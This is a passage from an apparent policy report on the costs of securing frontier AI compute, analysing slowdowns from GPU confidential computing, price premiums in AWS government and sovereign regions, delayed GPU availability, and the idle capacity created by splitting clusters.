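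Their own bandwidth figures don't fully support this explanation. They measured a loss of nearly 16% in all-reduce bandwidth on four B200s, which makes the same exchange take 1.19 times as long. For lost bandwidth alone to lengthen a step by 13%, all-reduces would have to fill about 70% of the normal step. Lost bandwidth couldn't lengthen the 8-bit run's steps by 24% even if its GPUs did nothing except exchange data, so something besides slower links must have added time.

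Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the 8-bit result has a similar problem. They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so the unchanged traffic takes up a larger share of it. But in normal mode the 8-bit step was 4% longer than the 16-bit step. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to the 8-bit step and 1.85 seconds to the 16-bit step. The timings still support their advice to use 16-bit arithmetic.

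They also tested only one way of dividing each model. In their inference tests, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss, so a different division might lower the training figure too.

### Fixed delays and the lost switch

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports larger losses. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential mode and bears the overhead itself. They fine-tuned two open models (trained them further on new examples) on eight-GPU servers. They did one run per mode and, in most cases, took the median speed over 80–100 steps.

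| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 1.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 1.42 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It needs less arithmetic per step, but the CPU still has to issue many of the same commands, so fixed delays take a larger share of each step's time.

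The H200 rows are the most informative because the H200, like other Hopper GPUs, does not encrypt NVLink, yet full fine-tuning on it still lost 18%. Small exchanges between GPUs took 9–13 microseconds longer in confidential mode on Hopper and 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell. Verma and Drean conclude that most of this delay is setup work that the GPU's firmware does for every exchange, whatever its size. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the exact cause is a guess.

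Launching a command also became slower, going from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300. Launches took about 3.5 times as long on Blackwell and about twice as long on Hopper. Most of the extra delay on Blackwell appeared when the researchers moved from one GPU to a group of two or more, and they could not explain why.

Blackwell's stricter security also prevents the NVLink switch, the chip that connects the GPUs, from doing the additions in an all-reduce. Normally each GPU sends its numbers to the switch once and gets the total back. Hopper's confidential mode trusts the switch, but Blackwell's does not, so the switch may handle only encrypted data, which it can't add up. Blackwell GPUs have to pass partial sums to each other and do the additions themselves, which uses link bandwidth and computing time. This may account for some of the time in Asad and Grunseid's runs that lower bandwidth can't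 explain.

The gap between the two sets of results probably comes mainly from software. Megatron is built for large training runs, while Verma and Drean used NeMo AutoModel, a more general NVIDIA tool. However, neither team ran the other's setup, and the GPUs and models also differed. For one server, an S of 1.11–1.13 is reasonable for carefully tuned training with 16-bit arithmetic, and about 1.25 for full fine-tuning with general-purpose tools.

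The slow path between CPU and GPU matters less within a server, because training moves little data over it in each step. Programmers usually speed up copies over this path with pinned memory, which the GPU can read directly. On the B300, confidential mode reduced pinned copies from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. Ordinary memory is therefore faster in confidential mode. Saving training progress also uses this path. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying 100 gigabytes off each GPU takes 10 seconds, or about 0.3% of training time if done hourly.

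### The 41-fold slowdown on H100s

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much higher overhead in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. On four GPUs, step time rose by an average factor of 8.68 across their benchmarks, and by a factor of 41.6 for GPT2-XL, an old language model. On eight GPUs, the average factor was 16 and the highest was 81.8.

The researchers, at the University of Southern California, studied data parallelism with a ring all-reduce. With four GPUs, each one splits its gradients into four chunks and passes one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers. After three such rounds, every GPU holds the finished total for one chunk, and three more rounds distribute the totals. In every round a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives. It also computes a tag that reveals tampering and checks the tag on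 the incoming data. For *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduces per step, the number of encryptions and decryptions on each GPU is:

**4 × k × (n − 1)**

ResNet-50, an image model, needs five all-reduces per step, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT2-XL needs 142, or 1,704 operations. The number is so high because PyTorch, the software used, sends gradients in small batches while the backward pass is still running. This normally lets communication overlap with computation, and in normal mode communication took at most 2.6% of a GPT2-XL step.

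Lee and colleagues greatly reduced the slowdown by sending larger batches. Raising the batch size from 44 to about 430 megabytes cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9, while each transfer took only 1.6 times as long. The remaining slowdown was 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four. The four-GPU figure doesn't match the paper's report that the change made those runs 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times.

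The gap between a factor of 41 and one of 1.13 has several causes, and the most important is where the encryption happens. NVIDIA had not released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues emulated it with their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs' computing cores. Blackwell instead has cryptographic hardware on the NVLink connection that works at close to full speed, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth losses of 10–18%, which fits that claim.

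Lee and colleagues also did not check the emulated encryption between GPUs, which caused the slowdown, against real hardware. They compared the emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode and found an average difference of 1.3% for language models, but they used a single GPU, so the comparison covered only traffic between CPU and GPU.

The workload was also unusually unfavorable. GPT2-XL filled so much memory that each GPU could process only one example per step, so the GPUs did little arithmetic but still had to exchange up to 6 gigabytes of gradients. By contrast, each step of Asad and Grunseid's dense model involved about 14 seconds of work. If the all-reduces in GPT2-XL took 2.6% of a step and Blackwell's encryption made them 19% longer, the step would grow by only about 0.5%, plus the fixed delays.

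| | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Eight B200s | Eight B300s or H200s | Two to eight, H100 generation |
| Encryption between GPUs | In hardware | In hardware on B300, none on H200 | Emulated in software |
| Main exchange | Layer results or expert data | Varies with the training recipe | Gradients, in many small transfers |
| S | 1.11–1.24 | 1.22–1.48 | 8.68 on average with four GPUs, 3.03 for GPT2-XL after tuning |

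H100 buyers don't face the 41-fold slowdown because Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's mode for eight Hopper GPUs, leaves NVLink unencrypted. Lee and colleagues reject this mode because they assume an attacker can tap the links inside the server. A developer with the same concern could send the data through the CPU instead, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, but would lose most of NVLink's speed. Otherwise, it has to rely on guards and locked rooms to keep people away from the hardware.

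### Transfers between servers

Frontier training runs use thousands of servers, but none of the measurements above covers more than one. GPUs in different servers normally communicate through GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets the network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's current confidential modes block GPUDirect RDMA because the network card is outside the protected environment.

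The data has to go through both servers' CPUs. The sending GPU encrypts it and copies it to its CPU, which sends it over the network. The other server's CPU then passes it to the receiving GPU. Encrypted copies between CPU and GPU reach only about 10 gigabytes per second, while an 800-gigabit network card can carry 100 gigabytes per second. Lee and colleagues also expect the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server, but neither team measured it.

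As a rough estimate, suppose two servers train the 41-billion-parameter model together, with tensor parallelism inside each server and data parallelism between them. In 16-bit numbers the gradients take up 82 gigabytes, so each of a server's eight GPUs has to send and receive about 10 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.1 seconds over a direct 800-gigabit connection and at least 1 second through the CPU. The extra 0.9 seconds would add about 6% to the dense model's confidential step of 15.8 seconds. The mixture-of-experts model is about the same size, but its step takes only 2.4 seconds, so the same delay would add 38%.

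The actual overhead could be lower, since software can overlap part of the transfer with computation. It could also be much higher, because each GPU in a ring of many servers sends nearly twice as much data as in a pair, and a model with its experts split across servers would send data between them throughout the step. Developers would have strong reason to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server, which limits how they can divide a large model.

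Large inference services have the same problem. Many use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, and they move each conversation's cache from the first group to the second, usually over RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect this transfer to be harder in confidential mode, though they give no figure.

### How TDISP would remove the detour

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets data move between CPU and GPU without a bounce buffer, also works for network cards. The device proves its identity, and the link hardware then encrypts the data and protects it against tampering. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, they can exchange data directly inside the protected environment, which would make GPUDirect RDMA possible again.

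CPUs, GPUs, network cards and operating systems all have to support the TDISP standard, and in June 2026 Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in the Linux kernel. A developer that buys network cards without TDISP may still be left with the detour even after its GPUs support the standard.

TDISP would speed up traffic between CPU and GPU and between servers. It would not change the encryption on NVLink or let Blackwell's switches add encrypted numbers, so most of the 10–13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured inside one server would probably remain.

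### Rack-scale systems

Confidential computing across several Blackwell GPUs is recent. NVIDIA's release notes for version 580 of its driver list only a single-GPU confidential mode for the B200. The 2026 tests used version 595, and NVIDIA now supports groups of up to eight B200s or B300s.

NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. StorageReview reports that it encrypts every link in the rack. NVIDIA said in a briefing, covered in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, that the rack protects training data, among other things. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios as the alternative based on open standards. Vera Rubin was in production by June 2026, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists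 CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Lambda among the cloud companies adopting its confidential computing.

A larger protected group should help training, because 72 GPUs can exchange data over NVLink without using the slower network. Developers could spread tensor and expert parallelism over a whole rack. But each exchange would involve more GPUs, and in the inference tests on Blackwell the performance loss grew with the number of GPUs in an exchange.

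NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for existing Grace Blackwell racks on October 21, 2026, according to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor. It runs without the usual confidential virtual machine, so the customer has to build and harden the host operating system and all the software above it. On its confidential computing page, NVIDIA presents it as a way for frontier model builders to use other companies' infrastructure. For these developers, the hardening work is mostly a fixed cost.

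Racks still have to exchange data with each other. According to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), Google plans clusters of up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site. That is more than 1,100 racks. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA advertises network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second for Vera Rubin. That figure is the encryption's capacity and doesn't show how fast a training run would go.

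Nobody appears to have published a measurement of training in confidential mode on more than one server. The largest published tests used eight GPUs, one ten-thousandth of the maximum Google plans for a single site. Applying the single-server S of 1.11–1.27 to a cluster of thousands of GPUs assumes that the network adds no further delay, which is unlikely while data still has to detour through the CPU.

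## Prices of government, sovereign and isolated cloud regions

Confidential computing makes a job run longer, while moving the job to a more protected part of the cloud changes the price of each GPU-hour, which is P in the overhead factor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes prices for identical GPU servers in ordinary and government regions, which allows a close comparison. In August 2026 it charged 4.2% more for reserved B200 and B300 servers in its US government regions. Other services and other ways of buying carry premiums of roughly 15–20%, but prices differ by about as much among AWS's ordinary regions.

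### What each kind of region adds

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as a unit, and customers choose which region their jobs run in. Almost anyone can use commercial regions. Providers also run restricted regions, which differ in who may use them, who operates the machines, and how much they depend on the provider's other systems.

AWS GovCloud (US) consists of two such regions. According to AWS, only US citizens maintain them. Customers must be US persons with a separate account, and defense contractors can use GovCloud for data covered by US arms-export rules. AWS describes it as having the "same high level of security" as its other regions, so the main addition is the restrictions on who can maintain and use it. AWS may still assign support requests to engineers outside the United States, with US-based engineers helping when a case requires access to restricted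 resources.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes a cloud with its own systems for user identities, billing and usage records. Only EU residents operate it. In exceptional cases some of them can use a copy of the source code, so the cloud could keep running if it lost contact with the rest of the world.

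This design mainly addresses European governments' worries about depending on a foreign company. European.cloud points out that Amazon owns the whole operating company and argues that the US CLOUD Act, which can force American providers to hand over data they store abroad, still applies. The separation offers some protection against theft because fewer people can reach the machines, but Amazon did not design it around the attackers in RAND's upper levels.

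AWS also runs regions for classified US government work, which have no connection to the public internet. AWS (2024) announced H100 servers for its Secret region without giving a price and asked interested customers to get in touch. Customers who need stricter isolation can have AWS equipment installed at a location they choose, including their own data center.

| Kind of region | Main additions to a commercial region | GPUs on offer include | Price compared with a commercial region |
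|---|---|---|---|
| AWS commercial, US | None | B300 | Baseline |
| AWS GovCloud (US) | Maintenance by US citizens, US customers only, separate accounts | B300 | 4.2% more for reserved B200 and B300 servers |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate infrastructure, staff resident in the EU, own identity and billing systems | L4, a small GPU | About 15% more for six services without GPUs |
| AWS Secret | Classified work, no public internet connection | H100 | On request |

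### Reserved GPU servers

AWS sells advance reservations of GPU servers under the name Capacity Blocks. The customer pays for the whole reservation up front, so this price can be combined with U. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed these hourly rates for eight-GPU servers in August 2026:

| GPUs | Cheaper regions | Price | Dearer regions | Price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
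| B200 | Ohio, Virginia, Oregon, Mumbai | $98.84 | GovCloud, both regions | $102.96 | 4.2% |
| B300 | Virginia, Oregon, Atlanta | $112.32 | GovCloud (US-East) | $117.00 | 4.2% |
| H100 | London, Mumbai, Tokyo and others | $37.76 | US commercial regions | $41.53 | 10.0% |
| H200 (P5en servers) | London, Mumbai, Tokyo and others | $49.93 | US commercial regions | $54.92 | 10.0% |

The first two rows compare the same hardware under the same contract at the same time, with both regions in the United States, and give a P of 1.042. AWS (2026) allows GovCloud reservations of up to 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, for up to six months. Reserving 64 B200 servers for 30 days costs about $4.74 million in GovCloud and $4.55 million in a US commercial region, a difference of $190,000.

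The last two rows compare commercial regions with each other. An American customer pays 10% more for H100s in Ohio than in London, although AWS describes the two regions as equally secure. This difference is more than twice the GovCloud premium.

Reservation prices also change a great deal, because AWS updates them regularly according to supply and demand. In a worked example on its pricing page, AWS lists an H100 server in Ohio at $31.46 an hour in March 2025. The same reservation cost $41.53 in August 2026, or 32% more. The 4.2% premium may therefore change, since AWS can change the two prices behind it independently. AWS had scheduled its next update for October 2026.

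The 64-server limit also makes it uncertain whether the figure applies to frontier AI, because a company that needs tens of thousands of GPUs for a training cluster negotiates a contract or builds its own data center. The premium in a negotiated contract could be lower because the provider is sure of its income, or higher because the provider has to build secure capacity for a single buyer.

A government region may also lack the cheapest suitable hardware. AWS's price list includes a rack of 72 B200 GPUs only in Dallas, at $10.58 per GPU-hour, compared with $12.36 for a GPU in an ordinary eight-GPU server. A customer that moves from the Dallas rack to eight-GPU servers in GovCloud pays $12.87, 22% more per GPU. It also loses the fast NVLink connection across the rack, which could lengthen large training jobs. Selection is narrower for ordinary computing too. *GovCloud (US-East)*, a page on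 the independent price tracker CloudPrice, lists 561 of AWS's 1,424 server types as available in that region.

### On-demand GPU servers

On-demand customers rent by the hour with no reservation, so U is 1 for them. ec2db's *p5.48xlarge*, an independent price listing for AWS's eight-H100 server, gives hourly prices of $74.50 in GovCloud (US-West), $60.54 in Northern Virginia and $74.50 in Mumbai. At face value, GovCloud costs 23% more than Northern Virginia and the same as Mumbai, which is a commercial region.

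However, this listing appears to mix prices for different operating systems. AWS adds nothing for basic Linux on this server, but it charges extra for commercial versions. Several of ec2db's figures differ from prices on other trackers by exactly one of these charges:

| Region | ec2db's hourly price | Matching operating-system charge | Price without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $58.90 | Red Hat with high availability, $3.86 | $55.04 |
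| Canada (Central) | $67.16 | Red Hat with high availability, $3.86 | $63.30 |
| Tokyo | $68.93 | SUSE, $0.13 | $68.80 |
| Northern California | $69.14 | Ubuntu Pro, $0.34 | $68.80 |
| GovCloud (US-West) | $74.50 | Red Hat, $1.84 | $72.65 |
| Mumbai | $74.50 | Red Hat, $1.84 | $72.65 |
| Northern Virginia | $60.54 | None apparent | $60.54 |

DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* also lists $68.80 for Northern California. The adjusted Oregon price equals the $55.04 that Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* listed for Virginia in April 2026. Without the Red Hat charge, the GovCloud and Mumbai prices are exactly 1.20 times ec2db's Virginia price, so the GovCloud premium is more likely to be 20% than 23%.

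The GovCloud premium over Virginia is uncertain because ec2db's Virginia price is exactly 10% higher than Holori's, and neither site explains the difference. If ec2db's GovCloud and Mumbai prices include the same extra 10%, it cancels out and the premium is 20%. If they don't, the premium is 32%. The 20% figure fits better because AWS appears to set regional prices at round multiples of the Virginia price, such as 1.15 for Canada and 1.25 for Tokyo and Northern California. Both sites are third-party records of AWS's prices, so a buyer would need a quotation from AWS to settle the question.

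Purchase terms can affect the price more than the region does. Holori lists a one-year commitment to this type of server in Virginia at $34.68 an hour, 37% below the on-demand price. A developer that moves to a restricted region and has to rent on demand there would lose that discount and also pay the regional premium. Comparing a committed price in an ordinary region with an on-demand price in a restricted one would greatly overstate the cost of security.

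### Security or region size

GovCloud has extra costs because it can't draw on AWS's worldwide workforce for maintenance and has to run its own accounts and access systems. But the price difference between GovCloud and commercial regions doesn't show how large these costs are, since AWS charges similar or larger premiums in regions without such restrictions. On-demand H100 servers cost 25% more in Northern California than in Virginia, though both are commercial US regions. CloudPrice compared prices for a standard set of servers and found nine of 36 AWS regions more expensive than GovCloud (US-East), which was 17.8% above the cheapest.

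Region size could explain part of the GovCloud premium. A smaller region divides the cost of buildings, operators and spare machines among fewer customers, and other regions can't use a separate region's idle capacity. These costs result from isolation, so a developer that needs it would still have to pay them, but a larger secure region could spread them more widely.

Prices also depend on what customers are willing to pay. A defense contractor with export-controlled data has few alternatives to a government cloud, which may allow AWS to charge more than the extra cost. AWS could also accept a lower margin to win government business. The 4.2% and 20% premiums therefore show what a developer would pay at list prices, but they are weak evidence of what the extra security costs AWS. They also cover only GovCloud's level of protection, not the data caps, isolated networks or intelligence-grade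 buildings in the SL5 draft.

### The European premium

*AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026), by tecRacer, a consultancy that helps companies use AWS, compared the prices of six services in the European Sovereign Cloud and in AWS's commercial region in Frankfurt. The services, which included storage, databases and ordinary servers, all cost about 15% more in the sovereign cloud. A small server without a GPU, for example, cost $42.19 a month instead of $36.74. The sovereign cloud did not yet have any GPUs when tecRacer compared the prices.

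Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, reported in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* that AWS estimated the premium at 10–15%. Patience added that AWS's US government cloud and similar services from rival providers carry a comparable premium. AWS's estimate is higher than the 4.2% premium on reserved GPU servers, perhaps because it covers a broad mix of services and AWS sets the reservation prices separately.

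The website european.cloud found no premium. Its comparison showed the sovereign cloud 1–2% cheaper than Frankfurt for storage, a server and a database, probably because it read Frankfurt's dollar prices as euros. AWS lists sovereign prices in euros and Frankfurt prices in dollars. The Frankfurt storage price on european.cloud is €25.09, while tecRacer gives $250.88 for what appears to be ten times as much storage. The same error would explain the 1–2% difference, since tecRacer's euro prices are also about 1.3% lower than the dollar prices before currency conversion.

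The sovereign cloud's premium over Frankfurt depends on the exchange rate. tecRacer converted at about $1.16 per euro. If the euro fell to $1.05 and AWS kept both price lists unchanged, the sovereign cloud would be only 3.6% more expensive than Frankfurt.

None of these figures covers hardware for frontier AI. The sovereign cloud launched without GPUs, and AWS added servers with L4 GPUs in May (AWS 2026). Each L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight has 192, compared with 1,440 for one with eight B200s. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so they would have to be split across many L4 servers, joined by links much slower than NVLink.

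A separate cloud also has large fixed costs. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in its sovereign cloud in Germany. Microsoft closed its separate German cloud in 2021 after low interest and operational difficulties, according to european.cloud. If too few customers sign up, the provider has to raise prices, accept losses or close the region.

### Confidential, dedicated and in-country service

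Any surcharge that a provider adds to the hourly rate for confidential mode belongs in P, separate from the slowdown in S.

Stricter separation doesn't guarantee that confidential computing is available. According to AWS, its European Sovereign Cloud doesn't support SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the TEE, or Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own isolated environments. It also lacks Capacity Blocks, one way to reserve GPUs. Unlike RAND's security levels, the kinds of region don't build on each other, so a developer that needs both a separate operator and encrypted memory would have to check for each.

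AWS charges the same price per GPU for reserving a whole server as for reserving a single GPU. In Virginia, one H100 costs $5.19 an hour and a server with eight costs $41.53. A company with enough work for all eight GPUs can therefore keep other customers off its server at no extra cost. It still shares the data center, its networks and its operators with other customers.

Keeping computing in one country can cost more or less than running it in the United States, depending on the contract. In Japan, reserved H100 servers cost 9% less than in US commercial regions, but on-demand ones cost about 25% more than in Virginia. In Canada, the on-demand premium is about 15%. Reserved B200 servers cost the same in Mumbai as in the United States. The hardware in each comparison is the same, so local demand and AWS's pricing decisions probably influence these gaps more than any requirement to keep data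 in the country.

### How late new GPUs arrive

Restricted regions often get new GPUs later than commercial ones. AWS launched H100 servers in Virginia and Oregon in July 2023 (AWS, 2023), almost 13 months before its Secret region got them. It launched B200 servers commercially in May 2025 (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025). It announced them for GovCloud almost a year later (AWS, 2026).

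The delay was shorter for the B300. It became available in Oregon in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). A repost of an AWS notice, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), has an update date of April 14, 2026, about five months later.

| GPU | Commercial launch | Arrival in a restricted region | Delay |
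|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | July 26, 2023 | Secret, August 15, 2024 | Almost 13 months |
| B200 | May 15, 2025 | GovCloud (US-West), May 6, 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| B300 | November 18, 2025 | GovCloud (US-East), by April 14, 2026 | About 5 months |

Security checks may account for some of the delay, but commercial regions also wait for new chips. The B300 reached Northern Virginia on May 6, three weeks after GovCloud (*Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East*, 2026), and AWS added it in Hyderabad and São Paulo only at the end of August (AWS, 2026). AWS has to choose where to install a scarce new chip first, and for the B300 it put GovCloud ahead of most commercial regions.

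In two cases, AWS offered commercial customers a newer GPU within a year of adding an older one to a restricted region. It added A100 servers to GovCloud in August 2022 (AWS, 2022), and commercial customers could rent the next generation, the H100, 11 months later. The Secret region got H100 servers in August 2024, and commercial customers could rent B200s nine months later.

Purchasing options can also reach government regions late. AWS was already selling Capacity Blocks in Ohio in March 2025, but GovCloud customers could not reserve them until June 2026. Before then, a GovCloud customer that needed GPUs for a short project had to use another kind of contract, such as renting on demand.

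### What a year's wait costs

A customer waiting for a new GPU uses an older one in the meantime. The extra cost depends on how much faster and more expensive the new chip is. AWS says that a B200 server has up to twice the performance of its P5en server, which holds eight H200s. At the August 2026 reservation prices for US commercial regions, a job that takes 1,000 hours on a B200 server costs $98,840. The same job could take up to 2,000 hours on the H200 server and cost up to $109,840, or 11% more.

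That is an upper estimate, because "up to" describes AWS's best case. The B200 server costs 1.8 times as much per hour, so a job that runs less than 1.8 times as fast on it would be cheaper on the H200s. But the H200 servers take longer, so the customer may need twice as many to finish by the same date, and a secure site needs space and power for them all.

The B300 offers a larger saving for some work. AWS rates it at 1.5 times the B200's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, and its price is 13.6% higher. A job limited entirely by that arithmetic would therefore cost 32% more on B200s. Training with 16-bit numbers wouldn't gain this much from faster 4-bit arithmetic, but it could still benefit from the B300's larger memory and faster network.

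If GovCloud's 4.2% premium also applied to H200 servers, the older chip's 11% disadvantage would bring the total to about 16% more than B200s in a commercial region. The extra 11% ends when B200s arrive and returns if the next generation is also late. A customer that waits five months for new chips pays it for less of each chip's life than one that waits a year.

Price changes during the wait can outweigh these differences. From June 2025 AWS cut its on-demand prices by 44% for H100 servers, 33% for A100 servers and 25% for H200 P5en servers, according to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*. A customer that had to wait until after the cut to rent H100s paid far less per hour than one that started a year earlier. But prices can also rise during the wait, as the 32% increase in H100 reservation prices in Ohio shows.

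## Idle capacity when compute moves to dedicated clusters

A developer that moves work to its own hardened cluster also pays for the hours when its machines sit idle, which raises U, the utilization ratio in the overhead factor. Most plausible values of U lie between about 1.02 and 1.4, depending mainly on whether the isolated cluster has enough work of its own to fill the hours when demand is low.

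### Why a shared pool needs less spare capacity

Jobs arrive at irregular times, so a cluster needs some spare machines to start them promptly. When ten teams share a pool, one team is often busy while another is quiet, so total demand varies less, relative to its size, than each team's demand does. With ten separate clusters, jobs can wait in one while GPUs stand idle in another. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017), a tutorial on queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), attributes the advantage of large shared systems to this difference.

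Demand for inference also follows the working day. Users in Europe are at work while those in California sleep, so demand on a pool that serves both varies less over the day than demand on a pool that serves one. Some variation remains, though. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that demand at Runway, a company that makes video-generation models, peaks around 9 a.m. US Eastern time, bottoms out around 8 p.m., and can fall below half the peak, even though Runway's users live all over the world. Training and batch jobs can use the GPUs that are idle when inference demand is low, because no user is waiting for an immediate answer.

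Even a well-run pool needs some spare capacity. In Dorsey and Kafonek's example, 100 GPUs each handle one request per second and 95 requests arrive per second. A two-minute burst of 110 requests per second leaves 1,200 requests waiting. After the burst, the pool clears only five more requests per second than arrive, so it needs another four minutes to catch up.

### The square-root rule

Queueing theory has a simple rule for the capacity a pool needs:

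**capacity ≈ R + β√R**

R is the average load, meaning the average number of jobs that would be running if none had to wait. β is a safety factor that the operator chooses. The square root appears because, when jobs arrive independently, the number running typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. This difference is about 10 jobs for an average load of 100, and about 100 jobs for a load of 10,000.

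A larger β means shorter queues and more idle machines. Under Halfin and Whitt's 1981 formula, a little over a fifth of jobs in a large pool have to wait when β is 1, and fewer than 3% when β is 2. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) applies the rule outside computing, to nurses and hospital beds. *Optimality Gap of Asymptotically-derived Prescriptions with Applications to Queueing Systems* (2012) proves that, for the basic queue with many identical servers, the rule's cost approaches the minimum as the load grows.

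With β = 1, splitting one pool into ten equal ones has these effects:

| Average load | Arrangement | Job slots needed | Spare capacity | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 large jobs | One pool | 110 | 10% | |
| 100 large jobs | Ten pools of 10 jobs | About 132 | 32% | 1.20 |
| 10,000 small jobs | One pool | 10,100 | 1% | |
| 10,000 small jobs | Ten pools of 1,000 jobs | About 10,316 | 3% | 1.02 |

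R is measured in jobs, not GPUs. A hundred jobs of 1,000 GPUs each and 10,000 jobs of ten GPUs each both fill 100,000 GPUs on average, but splitting the cluster adds almost ten times as much idle capacity in the first case. A frontier developer may have a very large cluster and still run so few jobs at once that splitting it adds substantial idle capacity.

However, few developers would create ten equal pools for security. With two pools of 50 large jobs, the developer needs 114 slots instead of 110, so U is 1.04. If it isolates only a tenth of the large jobs, it needs about 113 slots in total. The isolated pool needs 32% spare capacity, but it is a small part of the total capacity.

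A team that accepts longer queues can also run a hardened cluster nearly full. Its overhead then takes the form of delay.

### Peaks that coincide, large jobs and failures

The rule assumes that jobs arrive independently, but researchers rush before the same launch and customers work the same hours. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) extends the rule to burstier arrivals by replacing the square root with a higher power of the load, between one half and one. With an exponent of 0.75 and the same safety factor of 1, the 10,000 small jobs need 10% spare capacity in one pool and 18% in ten, which raises U from 1.02 to 1.07. With an exponent of 1, as when teams' peaks always coincide, spare capacity is proportional to load, so splitting the pool requires no extra capacity.

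The rule ignores that large jobs need GPUs that are close together. A job that needs 8,000 GPUs can't run on two half-empty clusters of 8,000, but it might run on a half-empty cluster of 16,000 if the free GPUs are in the right places. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) calculates how many large jobs would fit into the idle capacity of a cluster shared by 81 Alibaba departments. On NVIDIA's H20 chips, 32 jobs of 128 GPUs would fit if their parts could be anywhere, and 17 if each job had to stay under one network switch. For jobs of 256 GPUs, the numbers fell to 15 and 4. On the older A100, no job of either size would fit under one switch.

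Smaller jobs can block larger ones even when plenty of GPUs are free. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) examines a 90-minute window of recorded jobs in which the next job in line needed more than 30 completely empty servers. Under the usual scheduling methods, only 20 to 30 were empty, and the rest of the free GPUs were scattered among partly occupied servers. Utilization stayed between 80% and 90% while the job waited. A scheduler that moved small jobs out of the way reduced the blocking to about 10 minutes in total. A developer can move jobs this way within a hardened cluster, but not across a security boundary.

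Clusters also need spare servers to cover failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta had hundreds of unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, most of them caused by hardware. However, splitting a fleet into smaller clusters adds few spares relative to the fleet's size. If 1% of servers are down at any time, the square-root rule with β = 1 gives about 13 spares for a cluster of 1,000 servers and two for each of ten clusters of 100, or 20 in total. The difference is 0.7% of the fleet.

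### Google's experiments with splitting clusters

The most careful experiments on splitting clusters are from Google and are more than a decade old. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) studied the system that assigns Google's jobs to machines. Borg managed machines in groups called cells, with a median size of about 10,000.

The researchers simulated the splits instead of dividing live cells. They recorded all the jobs and machines in 15 cells at one moment on October 1, 2014, and used a simulator that ran Borg's real scheduling code. For each arrangement, they removed machines and repacked every job from scratch until the work no longer fit. They did this 11 times per cell with different random choices and used the 90th percentile of the resulting sizes, since an administrator would want to be reasonably sure that everything fits. Because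 the work stays the same, 20% more machines corresponds to a U of 1.20.

Separating production services, such as Gmail and web search, from batch jobs required 20–30% more machines in the median cell. Giving each of the largest users a private cell required 20–150% more, depending on the cell. Randomly dividing each cell's jobs among two, five or ten smaller cells also required significantly more machines.

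The square-root rule would predict a much smaller loss for cells of this size. Most of the 20–30% comes from resources that production services reserve for rare spikes and usually leave unused. Borg runs batch jobs on these unused resources, but when production and batch jobs are in separate cells, the batch jobs need their own machines and the reserve sits idle.

Sharing slowed programs slightly. Processors in shared cells took about 3% more cycles per instruction than those in dedicated cells, though the comparison was difficult because the cells ran different programs. Verma and colleagues concluded that the machines saved by sharing easily outweighed the slowdown.

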